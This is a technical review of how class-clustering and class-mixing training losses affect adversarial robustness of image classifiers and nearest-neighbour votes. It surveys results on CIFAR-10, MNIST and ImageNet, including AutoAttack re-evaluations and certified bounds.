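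They also looked for three symptoms of gradient masking from the list by Athalye and colleagues, and found none. Attacking the prototype loss as well as the cross-entropy lowered the PGD figure only to 27.09%, so by these tests the robustness was real.

Pang and colleagues ran PGD for 50 steps at 8/255. A 32-layer network trained with their loss reached 24.8% accuracy, against 3.6% for cross-entropy and 4.3% for cross-entropy plus the original centre loss. Preset centres in random directions gave 18.4%. They took this as evidence that dense features help on their own and that spreading the centres evenly helps further. A 110-layer network reached 31.4%. Clean accuracy was at most about one percentage point lower than with cross-entropy. They also tried attacks matched to their loss, black-box attacks, and up to 200 steps of PGD, and concluded that the robustness did not come from masking.

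One of their own measurements was less encouraging. The C&W attack found successful perturbations with a mean L2 norm of 0.17, up from 0.07 for the cross-entropy network. For adversarially trained networks, the mean was at least 0.63. Even if this increase was real, it closed only a small part of the gap with adversarial training.

### What stronger attacks left

Croce and Hein included models from both groups when they tested AutoAttack. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, at a perturbation limit of 8/255, under each of the four attacks and under all four combined. For the combined figure, an image counts as correct only if every attack fails on it. Two of the attacks are versions of PGD, one using cross-entropy and the other using a ratio of logits that does not change when all the logits are rescaled.

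| | Mustafa and colleagues, ResNet-110 | Pang and colleagues, ResNet-110 | Pang and colleagues, ResNet-32 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 89.16 | 93.52 | 80.89 |
| Under attack, as first reported | 32.32 | 31.4 | 55.0 |
| PGD with cross-entropy | 8.16 | 89.48 | 57.07 |
| PGD with the logit ratio | 1.13 | 0.00 | 43.50 |
| FAB | 0.71 | 0.00 | 44.06 |
| Square Attack (black-box) | 33.91 | 35.82 | 49.73 |
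| All four combined | 0.28 | 0.00 | 43.48 |

FAB alone brought both of the 110-layer networks below 1%. The appendix confirms that Croce and Hein tested the Max-Mahalanobis loss both with and without adversarial training, and the 31.4% is the figure Pang and colleagues gave for the 110-layer network without it. It is less certain whether the prototype model was adversarially trained, because the appendix lists it only as a publicly available ResNet-110. Its reported 32.32% is much nearer to the results Mustafa and colleagues published without adversarial training than to the 42% to 52% they published with it for iterative attacks.

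The two failures look different. Against the Max-Mahalanobis model, PGD with cross-entropy achieved almost nothing, while a black-box attack succeeded on most images, which is a symptom of masked gradients. The prototype model showed no such symptom, since every white-box attack beat the black-box one, but a better-tuned PGD with ordinary cross-entropy was enough to cut its accuracy to 8.16%. A defence can therefore pass every check for masking and still have almost no robustness. The first evaluation of the prototype model was probably too weak. Its iterative attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation limit, so a pixel that started from its original value could reach the limit only if every step moved it in the same direction.

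Tramèr and colleagues examined the Max-Mahalanobis loss as a representative of the many defences that replace cross-entropy in training. They reduced the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to below 0.5% at a perturbation limit of 0.031, and traced the misleading first result to the logits. The largest logit was typically near 0 and the rest near −200, about as expected when the squared distance between centres is 222. Logits this far apart make the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanish.

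Correcting the scale of the logits lowered accuracy only from 24% to 18%, so vanishing gradients were not the whole explanation. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that cross-entropy was a poor measure of progress against a model that classifies by distance to a centre. They also wrote that the original evaluation had not analysed adaptive attacks, which seems too harsh, since Pang and colleagues did adapt their attacks to the loss. But Pang and colleagues' untargeted PGD only drove features away from the correct centre, which need not bring them closer to a wrong one, and an image that survives an attack aimed at one wrong class may still fall to one aimed at another.

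These results also suggest that the earlier advantages of evenly spread centres over random ones, and of three depths over one, may reflect only how poorly a particular version of PGD attacked each model.

The adversarially trained network in the last column kept 43.48% accuracy, so it was usefully robust. Croce and Hein measured 44.04% for a larger network from Mądry and colleagues, trained adversarially with plain cross-entropy. The difference in size makes the comparison imperfect, but it gives no sign that the new loss added anything to adversarial training.

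None of these attacks targeted a neighbour vote, but the result probably carries over to one, at least for the Max-Mahalanobis loss. A model trained with this loss classifies by distance in feature space, so a successful attack leaves an image's features nearer to a wrong centre than to the right one. If the training images sit tightly around their centres, most of the image's nearest neighbours will also come from the wrong class.

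### Contrastive training without labels

Self-supervised contrastive training uses no labels and separates the classes less than losses that do. It makes two altered copies of each image, for example by cropping or recolouring, and pulls their features together. It pushes those features away from the features of every other image in the batch, including images of the same class.

Gupta, Akhtar and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning Leads to Higher Adversarial Susceptibility*, trained ResNet-50 networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 1,000 epochs each, with nearly identical image alterations, and averaged five runs. None of these networks had adversarial training. AutoAttack with a limit of only 1/255 gave these accuracies:

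| Training | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked | CIFAR-100, clean | CIFAR-100, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.4% | 18.6% | 74.9% | 13.6% |
| Supervised contrastive | 95.5% | 24.3% | 76.3% | 11.9% |
| Self-supervised contrastive | 92.7% | 13.7% | 68.9% | 8.7% |

The self-supervised features were the easiest to attack on both datasets. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to small margins between classes. Self-supervised training pushes all images apart and spreads them evenly over the available space, so each class covers a wide region and many images lie close to a boundary. On CIFAR-10, the average distance between images of different classes was 1.98 times the average distance within a class after supervised contrastive training, but only 1.19 times after self-supervised training. This ratio does not depend on the scale of the features.

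To test whether pushing apart images of the same class was the cause, they stopped pushing an image away from others whose features were already very similar to its own, since those were likely to share its class. They relaxed the threshold for similarity as training went on. Accuracy under the same attack on CIFAR-10 rose from 13.7% to 19.3%, about halfway to the supervised contrastive figure. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 trained with BYOL, a self-supervised method that pushes no images apart, scored 17.34% under AutoAttack at a limit of 0.25/255. The contrastive method SimCLR scored 4.41% and ordinary supervised training 16.16%.

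This is reasonable evidence that spreading a class out makes its images easier to attack. It doesn't isolate the effect of the margin, because Gupta and colleagues did not measure how far a given change to the pixels moved the features, and their modified training may have altered that too. The effect is also limited to very small perturbations. At 8/255, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of both the supervised and the self-supervised CIFAR-10 networks to 0.0%.

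### Recent claims for supervised contrastive training

Despite these results, some later work still pursues the idea that tighter classes give robustness without adversarial training. In *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks Through Supervised Contrastive Learning*, Wang, Nayyem and Rakin (2024) further trained a ResNet-18, already trained on CIFAR-100, with a mixture of cross-entropy and the supervised contrastive loss. They also tried a variant with explicit margins, which penalises pairs of images from the same class whose cosine similarity is below 0.5 and pairs from different classes whose similarity is above 0.1. They report better accuracy under attack than the original network's.

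They attacked only with FGSM, using a single step of 0.01, about a third of the usual limit. *ProFeAT* (2024), a study of self-supervised adversarial training, rejects even 20-step PGD for comparing defences and recommends AutoAttack or GAMA, a faster attack that gives similar estimates.

Gupta and colleagues found that a network can score much higher under FGSM than under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-10, their supervised contrastive network scored 38.8% under FGSM at 8/255, compared with 29.6% for the cross-entropy network. Under AutoAttack it scored only 11.5%, even at the smaller limit of 2/255. On CIFAR-100, the dataset that Wang and colleagues used, supervised contrastive training did slightly worse than cross-entropy even under FGSM, with 12.6% against 14.3%.

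## Training hidden layers to mix the classes

Losses that pull each class into its own cluster gave networks little protection against strong attacks. Frosst and colleagues instead trained with the soft nearest-neighbour loss and a negative α, which rewards a network for mixing the classes in its hidden layers.

This ought to make a neighbour vote easier to fool, because bringing wrong-class points closer narrows the margin. Frosst and colleagues sought other benefits, mainly better accuracy on new images and better recognition of unfamiliar inputs.

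### The argument for mixing

If training packs each class into one tight cluster, a new image whose features land in a cluster gets that cluster's label. This works well for images that land in one, but the training data provide little information about the space outside the clusters, so the network may label images there inconsistently. Frosst and colleagues argue that forcing each class into a single pure cluster can therefore harm both generalisation and robustness.

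Training hidden layers to mix the classes is meant to make them group images by properties that several classes share, rather than by class. A layer might put a truck next to a ship because both pictures show a large grey object on a plain background. Later layers would combine many such properties to identify the class. Each class would then be spread over many groups.

Papernot and Frosst suggested two reasons why a neighbour search might work better on such features. Mixed classes overlap in the regions between dense clusters, so an ambiguous image would have neighbours with conflicting labels. An image unlike anything in the training set would also lack the features specific to any class, and so would be farther from the training images. Both reasons concern detecting doubtful inputs rather than labelling them correctly. With pure clusters, an image about halfway between two clusters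 can easily have all its nearest neighbours in one class, so a detector would not flag it.

The objection to tidy clusters applies most strongly to losses that give each class a single centre. Minimising the soft nearest-neighbour loss at a low temperature can leave a class in several clusters, so a positive α does not necessarily produce the arrangement Frosst and colleagues warn against.

A negative α reverses each point's gradient step, so the point moves towards the wrong class, but the size of the step still depends on the point's chance of a wrong draw. Images that already lie near another class therefore get mixed in further, and images deep inside a pure cluster hardly move. In the batch of four points on a line, at temperature 1, the point at 1 moves about 200 times as far towards class B as the point at 0. Frosst and colleagues similarly describe the effect as making features that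 are already similar more similar if their labels differ.

Maximising the soft nearest-neighbour loss also spreads the points out. In a toy experiment with random points in a plane, it scattered them over the whole area, whereas maximising the triplet loss squeezed them into a dense ring.

### What ordinary training does to each layer

Part of the case for mixing comes from networks trained with cross-entropy alone. Frosst and colleagues trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 and tracked the soft nearest-neighbour loss in each of its blocks, which are groups of consecutive layers. During training, the loss stayed roughly level or rose in the first three blocks and fell steadily in the last.

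They also measured the loss in each layer of the last block. It dropped sharply in all of them at the start of training, then rose again in every layer except the block's output layer, where it kept falling. They used cosine distance, so a change in the size of the features cannot explain the rise.

Frosst and colleagues interpret the rise in the loss as a sign that lower layers find features shared by several classes. The rise alone doesn't confirm this, because the loss would also rise if a layer picked up details unrelated to any class. In a small network trained on MNIST, however, the loss fell at every layer, which they attribute to the digits being easier to separate as raw pixels.

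Other work compares the layers of a trained network and finds that the classes become more separated with depth. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) reports that separation improves steadily from layer to layer on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (2023), the ratio of the spread within classes to the spread between them shrinks by a roughly constant factor per layer. These results are compatible with the CIFAR-10 curves, because a lower layer can be more mixed than the layers above it and also more mixed than it was earlier in training.

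There is better evidence that separating the classes too early does harm. *End-to-End Training Induces Information Bottleneck through Layer-Role Differentiation* (Sakamoto and Sato, 2024) compared ordinary training with layer-wise training, in which each layer has its own loss and no gradient passes back to the layers before it. With a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, ordinary cross-entropy training reached 94.7% accuracy, while layer-wise training, with a small linear classifier attached to each block, reached 89.9%. In the layer-wise network, a linear classifier could separate the classes well after only a few blocks, but further blocks added almost nothing. When Sakamoto and Sato then retrained those later blocks together in the ordinary way, accuracy rose only to 90.8%, apparently because the early blocks had discarded information that the later ones needed.

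Applying the supervised contrastive loss directly to every layer's features did more damage, giving 73.2% accuracy, compared with 96.3% when it was applied only at the end of the network. This doesn't settle what a positive α would do, because in Frosst and colleagues' objective the cross-entropy gradient still reaches every layer, so early layers can keep whatever information the output depends on. The experiment shows that greedy separation is harmful, but not that deliberate mixing helps.

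The layer just before the logits may need different treatment from the rest. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?*, trained ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet with nine different objectives, eight networks for each. They measured class separation in that layer as one minus the ratio of the average cosine distance within classes to the average distance overall, so a higher value means tighter classes. Three of the nine objectives show the pattern:

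| Objective | Class separation | ImageNet accuracy | Neighbour vote on Food-101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0% | 60.9% |
| Cross-entropy on cosine similarities | 0.641 | 77.9% | 45.5% |
| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2% | 27.7% |

The last column gives the accuracy of a neighbour vote that uses the same frozen features for a different task, recognising dishes of food. Features that separated the classes less were much more useful for this task, which supports the idea that mixed features capture similarities beyond the training classes. But on ImageNet itself, every objective that beat ordinary cross-entropy separated the classes more. Frosst and colleagues write in their introduction that the penultimate layer does not benefit from mixing, although their formula appears to include that layer.

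Kornblith and colleagues also found that the choice of objective made little difference to the first two thirds of the network. But their objectives all acted at the output, so the result doesn't show what a loss applied directly to the early layers would change.

### Accuracy and overfitting

Frosst and colleagues compared networks trained with cross-entropy alone to networks trained with cross-entropy plus the reward for mixing. For MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, they used a network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives the whole output of the previous layer. They trained it for 14,000 steps in batches of 256. For CIFAR-10, they trained a 15-layer ResNet for 106 epochs, or passes through the training set. To isolate the effect of the loss, they used no other regularisers (methods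 of limiting overfitting), so all the accuracies are below the best of the time.

| Dataset | Runs | Cross-entropy alone, average | With mixing, average | Cross-entropy alone, best | With mixing, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4 | 98.82% | 99.16% | 98.83% | 99.23% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4 | 90.25% | 91.06% | 90.42% | 91.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 89.71% | 89.90% | 90.78% | 91.22% |

On SVHN the best run scored 88.81% with mixing and 87.63% without. The averages printed for SVHN are higher than these best runs and match the CIFAR-10 averages, so they are probably a copying error.

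The gain on MNIST removes more than a quarter of the errors. On CIFAR-10, the hardest of these datasets, the gain is about 19 more correct images out of 10,000. This is less likely to be luck over a hundred runs, but the table doesn't give the spread between runs, so it is hard to say how reliable the difference is. The abstract in the published proceedings calls the improvement in generalisation marginal, which seems right.

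Frosst and colleagues tested the sign of α in an automated search of 64 training runs on CIFAR-10, which varied the learning rate, the starting temperature and α, and allowed α to be positive or negative. The search settled on large negative values. This is useful evidence for mixing the classes, because the search could also have settled on positive values, which separate them. But a search of this kind tries promising regions more often, so positive values probably got fewer trials once negative ones were doing better. The published plot also shows accuracy on the test images. If the search used those accuracies to choose its settings, the chosen α would be slightly tuned to the test set, and a gain as small as 0.19 percentage points could partly reflect that.

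Frosst and colleagues suspected that mixing helps by reducing overfitting. To test this, they trained two networks with mixing and two without on SVHN for much longer than necessary. With mixing, the gap between training and test cross-entropy began to widen about 5,000 steps later and stayed smaller. They liken the loss to dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, and to label smoothing, which discourages overconfident predictions. Both also work by interfering with the main objective.

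If mixing is a regulariser, the natural comparison is with other regularisers, but the accuracy experiments did not include any. Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on ImageNet with several of their objectives and regularisers combined were no more accurate than networks trained with only one. They did not test mixing, but their result is a reason to doubt that its small gain would add much to a network that already uses dropout or label smoothing.

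### Are robust networks more mixed?

Frosst and colleagues claim that mixed features help to tell unusual inputs from ordinary ones, using the credibility scores of Deep k-Nearest Neighbors. They explicitly do not claim robustness to adversarial examples, and they acknowledge that a white-box attacker can still find them by following the gradients of a mixed network.

However, they argue that smaller class margins need not make a network more vulnerable. One reason they give is a theorem by Mahloujifar and colleagues (2018), which they cite as showing that models that concentrate data are more vulnerable. The theorem is about how the inputs are distributed, and it does not imply that tight clusters in a hidden layer make a network easier to attack.

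Their other reason comes from comparing two MNIST networks. They trained one on ordinary images and the other on PGD examples, following the procedure of Mądry and colleagues, with no loss term for mixing the classes in either case. They computed the soft nearest-neighbour loss on a batch of 128 test images at a temperature of 100. The last two columns below convert each loss into the typical chance (the geometric mean over the batch) of drawing a neighbour of the same class.

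| Layer | Loss, ordinary | Loss, PGD-trained | Chance, ordinary | Chance, PGD-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First convolutional | 1.39 | 2.21 | 25% | 11% |
| Second convolutional | 0.75 | 1.97 | 47% | 14% |
| Fully connected | 1.75 | 0.46 | 17% | 63% |
| Logits | 0.13 | 0.21 | 88% | 81% |

Frosst and colleagues emphasise the convolutional layers, where the robust network has the higher loss. In the fully connected layer, the robust network's loss is lower by just as much. This is the last hidden layer in the table, and a neighbour classifier would often search in this kind of layer. So even at face value, the figures do not show that robust networks mix the classes more in every layer.

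The figures are also doubtful. The 2.21 in the first convolutional layer is close to the 2.4 expected if neighbours carried no information about class, which corresponds to a 9% chance of drawing a neighbour of the same class. Yet classifying raw MNIST images by a vote of their nearest neighbours in the full training set is right more than 95% of the time. A batch of 128 offers far fewer neighbours, but it would still be strange if a single convolutional layer had removed nearly all of the similarity between images of the same digit.

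More likely, the fixed temperature was too high for the size of the features, which pushes the loss towards the uninformative value even if every point keeps the same neighbours. The same effect may explain why the ordinary network's fully connected layer has a loss of 1.75 although the classes are well separated in the logits.

Adversarial training changes the scale of a network's outputs. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, found that the largest logits, and the gaps between the largest and second-largest, were much smaller in adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks than in ordinary ones. It is unknown whether the MNIST network's hidden-layer outputs also shrank. Taking the minimum over temperatures, or using cosine distance as in the CIFAR-10 measurements, would have removed the effect of scale.

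Some evidence that does not depend on a temperature is consistent with the convolutional figures. Seguin and colleagues compared CIFAR-10 images with their nearest neighbours, the images whose logits had the highest cosine similarity to theirs. In an ordinary network, the neighbours varied in appearance but mostly shared the original image's class. In an adversarially trained network, they closely resembled the original in colour and shape, which fits the idea that robust networks group images by properties other than class. But Seguin and colleagues inspected examples without counting how many neighbours had the right label. The robust network was also less accurate on clean images (74.0% compared with 94.5%), so it would have had more wrong-class neighbours in any case.

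*Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) proposes the opposite, that adversarial training makes images of the same class cluster more, because features that survive an attack are more likely to be shared by the whole class. The paper suggests this to explain why adding a neighbour vote raised the accuracy of some adversarially trained networks, but it does not measure the clustering. The explanation fits the result for the fully connected layer in the MNIST table and later work on neural collapse under adversarial training.

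If the early layers of robust networks are more mixed, the mixing may be a by-product of robustness. In *Neural Population Geometry Reveals the Role of Stochasticity in Robust Perception*, Dapello, Feather and colleagues (2021) perturbed each of 100 ImageNet photographs in 50 ways, by up to 8/255 per pixel, and measured how widely the features of the perturbed copies spread at each layer. The spread grew from layer to layer in an ordinary ResNet-50 but stayed roughly constant in an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training evidently makes the features less sensitive to small changes in the image. A network that cannot magnify small differences between images may also separate similar-looking classes more gradually from layer to layer, which would leave its early layers more mixed. Rewarding a network for mixing would then copy a side effect of robustness without the low sensitivity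 that produces it.

### Later uses of the loss

Few later experiments directly test whether mixing the classes helps. Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022), in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*, used the loss only to measure how much attacked images mix with clean ones in networks trained on MNIST. They followed Frosst and colleagues in adjusting the temperature by gradient descent, but this was sometimes unstable when distances were large, so they left their CIFAR-10 network out of the analysis. The instability is a practical obstacle to repeating the MNIST comparison on harder images, at least with Euclidean distance. They suggested studying adversarially trained networks in future work.

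Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, did train networks to raise the loss, but they did it to help prove that a model had been copied. If a company sells access to a model, a rival can copy it by querying it and training a new model on the answers. To prove this, the company can teach its model a secret response, such as assigning any image that has a small white square in the corner to a particular class. But networks tend to handle such images with separate units, so a copy trained on answers to normal queries does not learn the response.

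Jia and colleagues therefore treated the marked images and the normal images of the target class as two groups, and trained the network to mix them in its hidden layers. The same units then handled both groups, so a stolen copy was more likely to learn the secret response. Stolen copies gave that response to more than 38% of marked images on average, compared with less than 10% for the best earlier method tested. Watermarking reduced the original models' accuracy by less than 0.81 percentage points on average across image and speech datasets.

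This is good evidence that raising the loss makes a network process two groups of inputs similarly. It provides little evidence about mixing the classes themselves, because both groups had the same label during training, so the network never had to produce different outputs for them.

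## Does separating the classes make a neighbour classifier harder to fool?

Training with a positive α separates the classes in a network's hidden layers, which should widen the margins in a neighbour vote. Whether this makes the vote harder to fool depends on how much the training also changes the features' sensitivity to the input.

### How far an image can safely move

A 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gives an image the label of the closest training image in feature space. If the network that computes the features is *L*-Lipschitz, the features move at most *L* times as far as the image does, so a perturbation δ moves them by at most *L*‖δ‖₂. Let *d*₊ be the distance from the image's features to the nearest training point of the right class, *d*₋ the distance to the nearest one of any wrong class, and *m* = *d*₋ − *d*₊ the margin. The triangle inequality then gives a guarantee in three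 steps.

1. The perturbation increases *d*₊ by at most *L*‖δ‖₂.
2. It reduces *d*₋ by at most *L*‖δ‖₂.
3. The margin therefore shrinks by at most 2*L*‖δ‖₂, and the label cannot change while ‖δ‖₂ is below *m*/(2*L*).

If a network has a margin of 10 and *L* = 40, no perturbation with a norm below 0.125 can change the label. For a second network with a margin of 4 and *L* = 2, that bound is 1, which is eight times as large even though the margin is less than half.

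The same argument applies to a vote among an odd number *k* of neighbours if *d*₊ and *d*₋ are instead the distances to the ((*k* + 1)/2)-th nearest point of each kind. For *k* = 75, if the 38th nearest right-class point is closer than the 38th nearest wrong-class point, the right class gets at least 38 of the 75 votes.

### What the loss leaves open

The soft nearest-neighbour loss has no term for *L*, and pushing the classes apart can force *L* up. If two images of different classes are a distance *r* apart in pixels and *D* apart in features, the features change at an average rate of *D*/*r* along the line between the images, so *L* is at least *D*/*r*.

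The point along that line where the features change matters just as much. Suppose the two images are 2 apart and their features are the single numbers 0 and 20. In one network the feature rises evenly, at a rate of 10. An attacker who starts from either image must go halfway, a distance of 1, before the other image becomes the nearer neighbour. In a second network the feature stays at 0 until the attacker has gone 0.1 from the first image, jumps to 20 by 0.2, and stays there. A perturbation of 0.15 is then enough to fool the classifier on the first image. Both networks have the same soft nearest-neighbour loss, because the loss depends only on the features of the training images.

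So the geometry doesn't say whether separation helps or hurts in practice. That takes an experiment.

### A direct test on MNIST

In *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor*, Sitawarin and Wagner trained seven networks on MNIST with the same architecture and no adversarial training. They then replaced each network's output with a vote among the 75 nearest neighbours in the features of the third convolutional layer.

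Four of the networks learned from class labels. One used plain cross-entropy, and one added the soft nearest-neighbour loss with α = 1. The other two used mixup, which trains on blends of two images and their labels; the "manifold" version also blends the features in hidden layers. The other three networks learned without class labels. One was an autoencoder, which learns to compress an image and then reconstruct it. Another was a variational autoencoder (VAE), which adds some randomness to the compressed version. The last learned to tell how far a digit had been rotated.

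For each test image, the neighbour-aware attack chose a group of training images, usually 100, from a nearby wrong class. It then used gradient descent to pull the test image's features towards theirs, and binary search to look for the smallest perturbation that would change the vote.

| Features used for the vote | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbation norm (L2) | Accuracy at norm 1 | Accuracy at norm 2 |
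|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 94.57% | 3.14 | 89.1% | 76.8% |
| Plain cross-entropy | 98.70% | 2.11 | 91.0% | 50.1% |
| Soft nearest-neighbour loss, α = 1 | 99.40% | 1.71 | 85.6% | 26.6% |
| Input mixup | 98.12% | 2.07 | 81.3% | 50.1% |
| Manifold mixup | 98.38% | 2.23 | 90.2% | 52.7% |
| Autoencoder | 95.09% | 3.07 | 88.6% | 74.5% |
| VAE | 96.80% | 2.09 | 82.0% | 48.8% |
| Rotation | 91.29% | 2.22 | 75.3% | 48.3% |

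Separating the classes gave the best clean accuracy, with fewer than half the plain network's errors, but also the lowest mean perturbation norm. At a perturbation norm of 2, the classifier correctly classified only about half as many test images with the separated features as with the plain ones.

Sitawarin and Wagner also used C&W to attack the networks' ordinary outputs, without the neighbour vote. The mean norm was 1.25 for the network trained with the soft nearest-neighbour loss and 1.47 for the plain one. The networks ranked in the same order under two different attacks on two different decision rules, so the result is less likely to be an accident of one attack.

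The absolute numbers are less reliable. Each is an upper bound, and the stronger attack in Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, reduced the norm for a vote on a plain network's features from 2.10 to 1.52. That attack was not tried on features trained with the soft nearest-neighbour loss. Much of the vote's apparent benefit may come from the weakness of the first attack. The test also covers only MNIST, and the published figures don't include the spread between training runs, so a gap of 0.4 between two networks could be partly luck.

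The autoencoder has a better mean norm than the other networks, and a vote on raw pixels does slightly better still, but both have several times the clean error of the plain network. At a norm of 1, the plain network's features still gave higher accuracy than either.

### Denser neighbourhoods, more sensitive features

To explain these results, Sitawarin and Wagner measured two properties of the features. One was local intrinsic dimension (LID), which describes how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance. The LID at an image is *d* if the number of points within a small distance *r* of it grows in proportion to *r* to the power *d*. If points are scattered evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the radius includes four times as many points, so the LID is 2, however many features each point has.

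The usual way to estimate LID takes the distances *r*₁, …, *rₖ* from an image to its *k* nearest neighbours, in increasing order, and computes

LID ≈ −1 / [ average over *i* of ln(*rᵢ*/*rₖ*) ]

Three neighbours at distances 0.5, 0.8 and 1 give an LID of about 3.3, while three at 0.9, 0.95 and 1 give about 19. In the second case the neighbours are almost equally far away, so a small movement of the image can change which is nearest. A high LID should therefore be bad for a neighbour search. Sitawarin and Wagner cite a theorem by Amsaleg and colleagues (2017) that, for 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers, the perturbation needed to make the *k*-th neighbour the nearest shrinks to zero as the LID grows towards infinity.

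The other property was sensitivity, measured by the spectral norm of the Jacobian, which is the table of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel. The norm is the largest factor by which the Jacobian can stretch a tiny change to the image. It describes the features only near that image, whereas *L* has to hold for every perturbation the guarantee covers. Sitawarin and Wagner averaged both properties over the first thousand test images.

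| Features | LID | Jacobian norm | Mean perturbation norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 12.87 | 1 | 3.14 |
| Plain cross-entropy | 8.51 | 26.24 | 2.11 |
| Soft nearest-neighbour loss, α = 1 | 7.00 | 37.83 | 1.71 |
| VAE | 9.38 | 2.12 | 2.09 |
| Autoencoder | 14.48 | 1.47 | 3.07 |

Their explanation is that the loss packs the neighbours more densely, which lowers the LID, but also makes the network more sensitive, and that the sensitivity has the larger effect. The table supports the second half of this explanation better than the first. Going by LID alone, the separated features should have been the hardest to fool and the autoencoder's the easiest, but the attack results were the reverse. One reason may be that LID describes the shape of the cloud of points and ignores the labels, while reordering neighbours only helps an attacker if the new ones belong to another class.

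The Jacobian norm is a better predictor of how hard a network is to fool, except for the VAE. A narrow margin would explain why the VAE is no harder to fool than the plain network, even though it is nearly as insensitive to input changes as the autoencoder.

Another problem is that the Jacobian norm grows with the scale of the features, which makes no difference to an attacker, so some of the rise from 26.24 to 37.83 could be harmless. Robustness depends on the margin relative to the sensitivity, and Sitawarin and Wagner give no margins for these features.

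If the perturbation norm is proportional to the margin divided by the Jacobian norm, then the drop from 2.11 to 1.71 means that the margin grew by about 17% while the sensitivity grew by 44%. The assumption is crude, particularly for a vote of 75 neighbours, but the margin probably did widen, just not enough to offset the increase in sensitivity.

### The same pattern with exact distances

In any such experiment, a better attack might change the ranking. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in *Provably Robust Metric Learning* by computing the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes each image's label. They could do this because their classifiers were simple: each multiplies the image by a learned matrix and then applies a 1-nearest-neighbour rule.

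One of the methods they tested was neighbourhood components analysis (NCA), which Goldberger and colleagues introduced and from which the soft nearest-neighbour loss derives. The table gives the share of MNIST test images that each classifier gets wrong when an attacker may use a perturbation of the given L2 norm. Wang, Liu and colleagues propose ARML, the method in the last row.

| Distance measure | Clean | Norm 0.5 | Norm 1 | Norm 2 |
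|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Euclidean | 3.3% | 11.2% | 27.4% | 78.8% |
| NCA | 2.5% | 14.0% | 45.2% | 97.7% |
| ARML | 2.4% | 8.9% | 22.2% | 75.7% |

NCA made fewer errors than plain Euclidean distance on clean digits but many more under attack. It did worse under attack on five of the six datasets. The exception was Splice, where Euclidean distance already misclassified 32% of the clean examples and so had little robustness to lose.

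A small example shows how this can happen. Each image consists of two numbers. The first is always 0 for class A and 1 for class B. The second runs from 0 to 20 for class A and from 10 to 30 for class B. With few training images, a Euclidean neighbour search makes mistakes where the second numbers overlap, because the nearest point may well come from the other class. Multiplying the first number by 100 removes those mistakes, but the classifier then relies only on that number. An attacker can therefore get any class A image classified as B by changing its original first number by about 0.5. Without the multiplication, and with plenty of training images, an attacker would have to move a class A image whose second number is 2 by about 6.5 to get it classified as B.

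ARML trains on a quantity that includes the sensitivity. For an image *x*, a classmate *x*₊ and an image *x*₋ of another class, it is

[ *d*(*x*, *x*₋) − *d*(*x*, *x*₊) ] / ( 2‖*M*(*x*₊ − *x*₋)‖₂ )

where *d*(*x*, *x*′) = (*x* − *x*′)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *x*′) is the squared distance after the learned stretching, and *M* is the learned matrix multiplied by its own transpose. The top is a margin in squared distances. The bottom is the fastest rate at which a change to the pixels can reduce that margin. Their ratio is exactly how far *x* has to move before *x*₋ becomes as close as *x*₊, and multiplying *M* by a constant doesn't affect it.

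On MNIST this gave the lowest error in every column, including the one for clean images. Grouping each class together evidently doesn't have to reduce robustness if the training objective also accounts for sensitivity. But the formula is exact because a matrix stretches space by the same amount at every point, which a deep network does not do. Wang, Liu and colleagues leave nonlinear versions to future work.

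### Certificates for deep features

For a network, the bound *m*/(2*L*) can still serve as a certificate, a perturbation size below which no attack can succeed. Sitawarin and Wagner used this to build a classifier that labelled each image by its single nearest neighbour. Their autoencoder's encoder had *L* = 1, so the certificate was half the margin. They trained the network to reconstruct its input and to keep each image far from the nearest image of another class in its batch, up to a cap.

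| Layer searched | Clean accuracy | Average certificate | Certified at norm 0.5 | Certified at norm 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 96.83% | 0.96 | 81.0% | 40.6% |
| First | 97.01% | 0.86 | 80.0% | 35.7% |
| Second | 97.23% | 0.78 | 76.5% | 26.8% |
| Third | 97.45% | 0.43 | 35.1% | 0.1% |
| Bottleneck | 97.52% | 0.39 | 26.7% | 0.0% |

As depth increases, accuracy rises slightly but the certificates become much weaker. With *L* = 1, a layer can reduce the distance between two images but cannot increase it. Distances to the wrong classes therefore shrink a little at each layer, which reduces the margins.

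The benefit of separation is also limited, because an image's features can never be farther from those of a wrong-class image than the two images are in pixels. The best possible network would keep the other classes at their original distance and pull images of the same class together until *d*₊ was zero. It would then certify half the pixel distance to the nearest wrong-class image. The tested network fell well short of this, since even its first layer certified less than a neighbour search on raw pixels.

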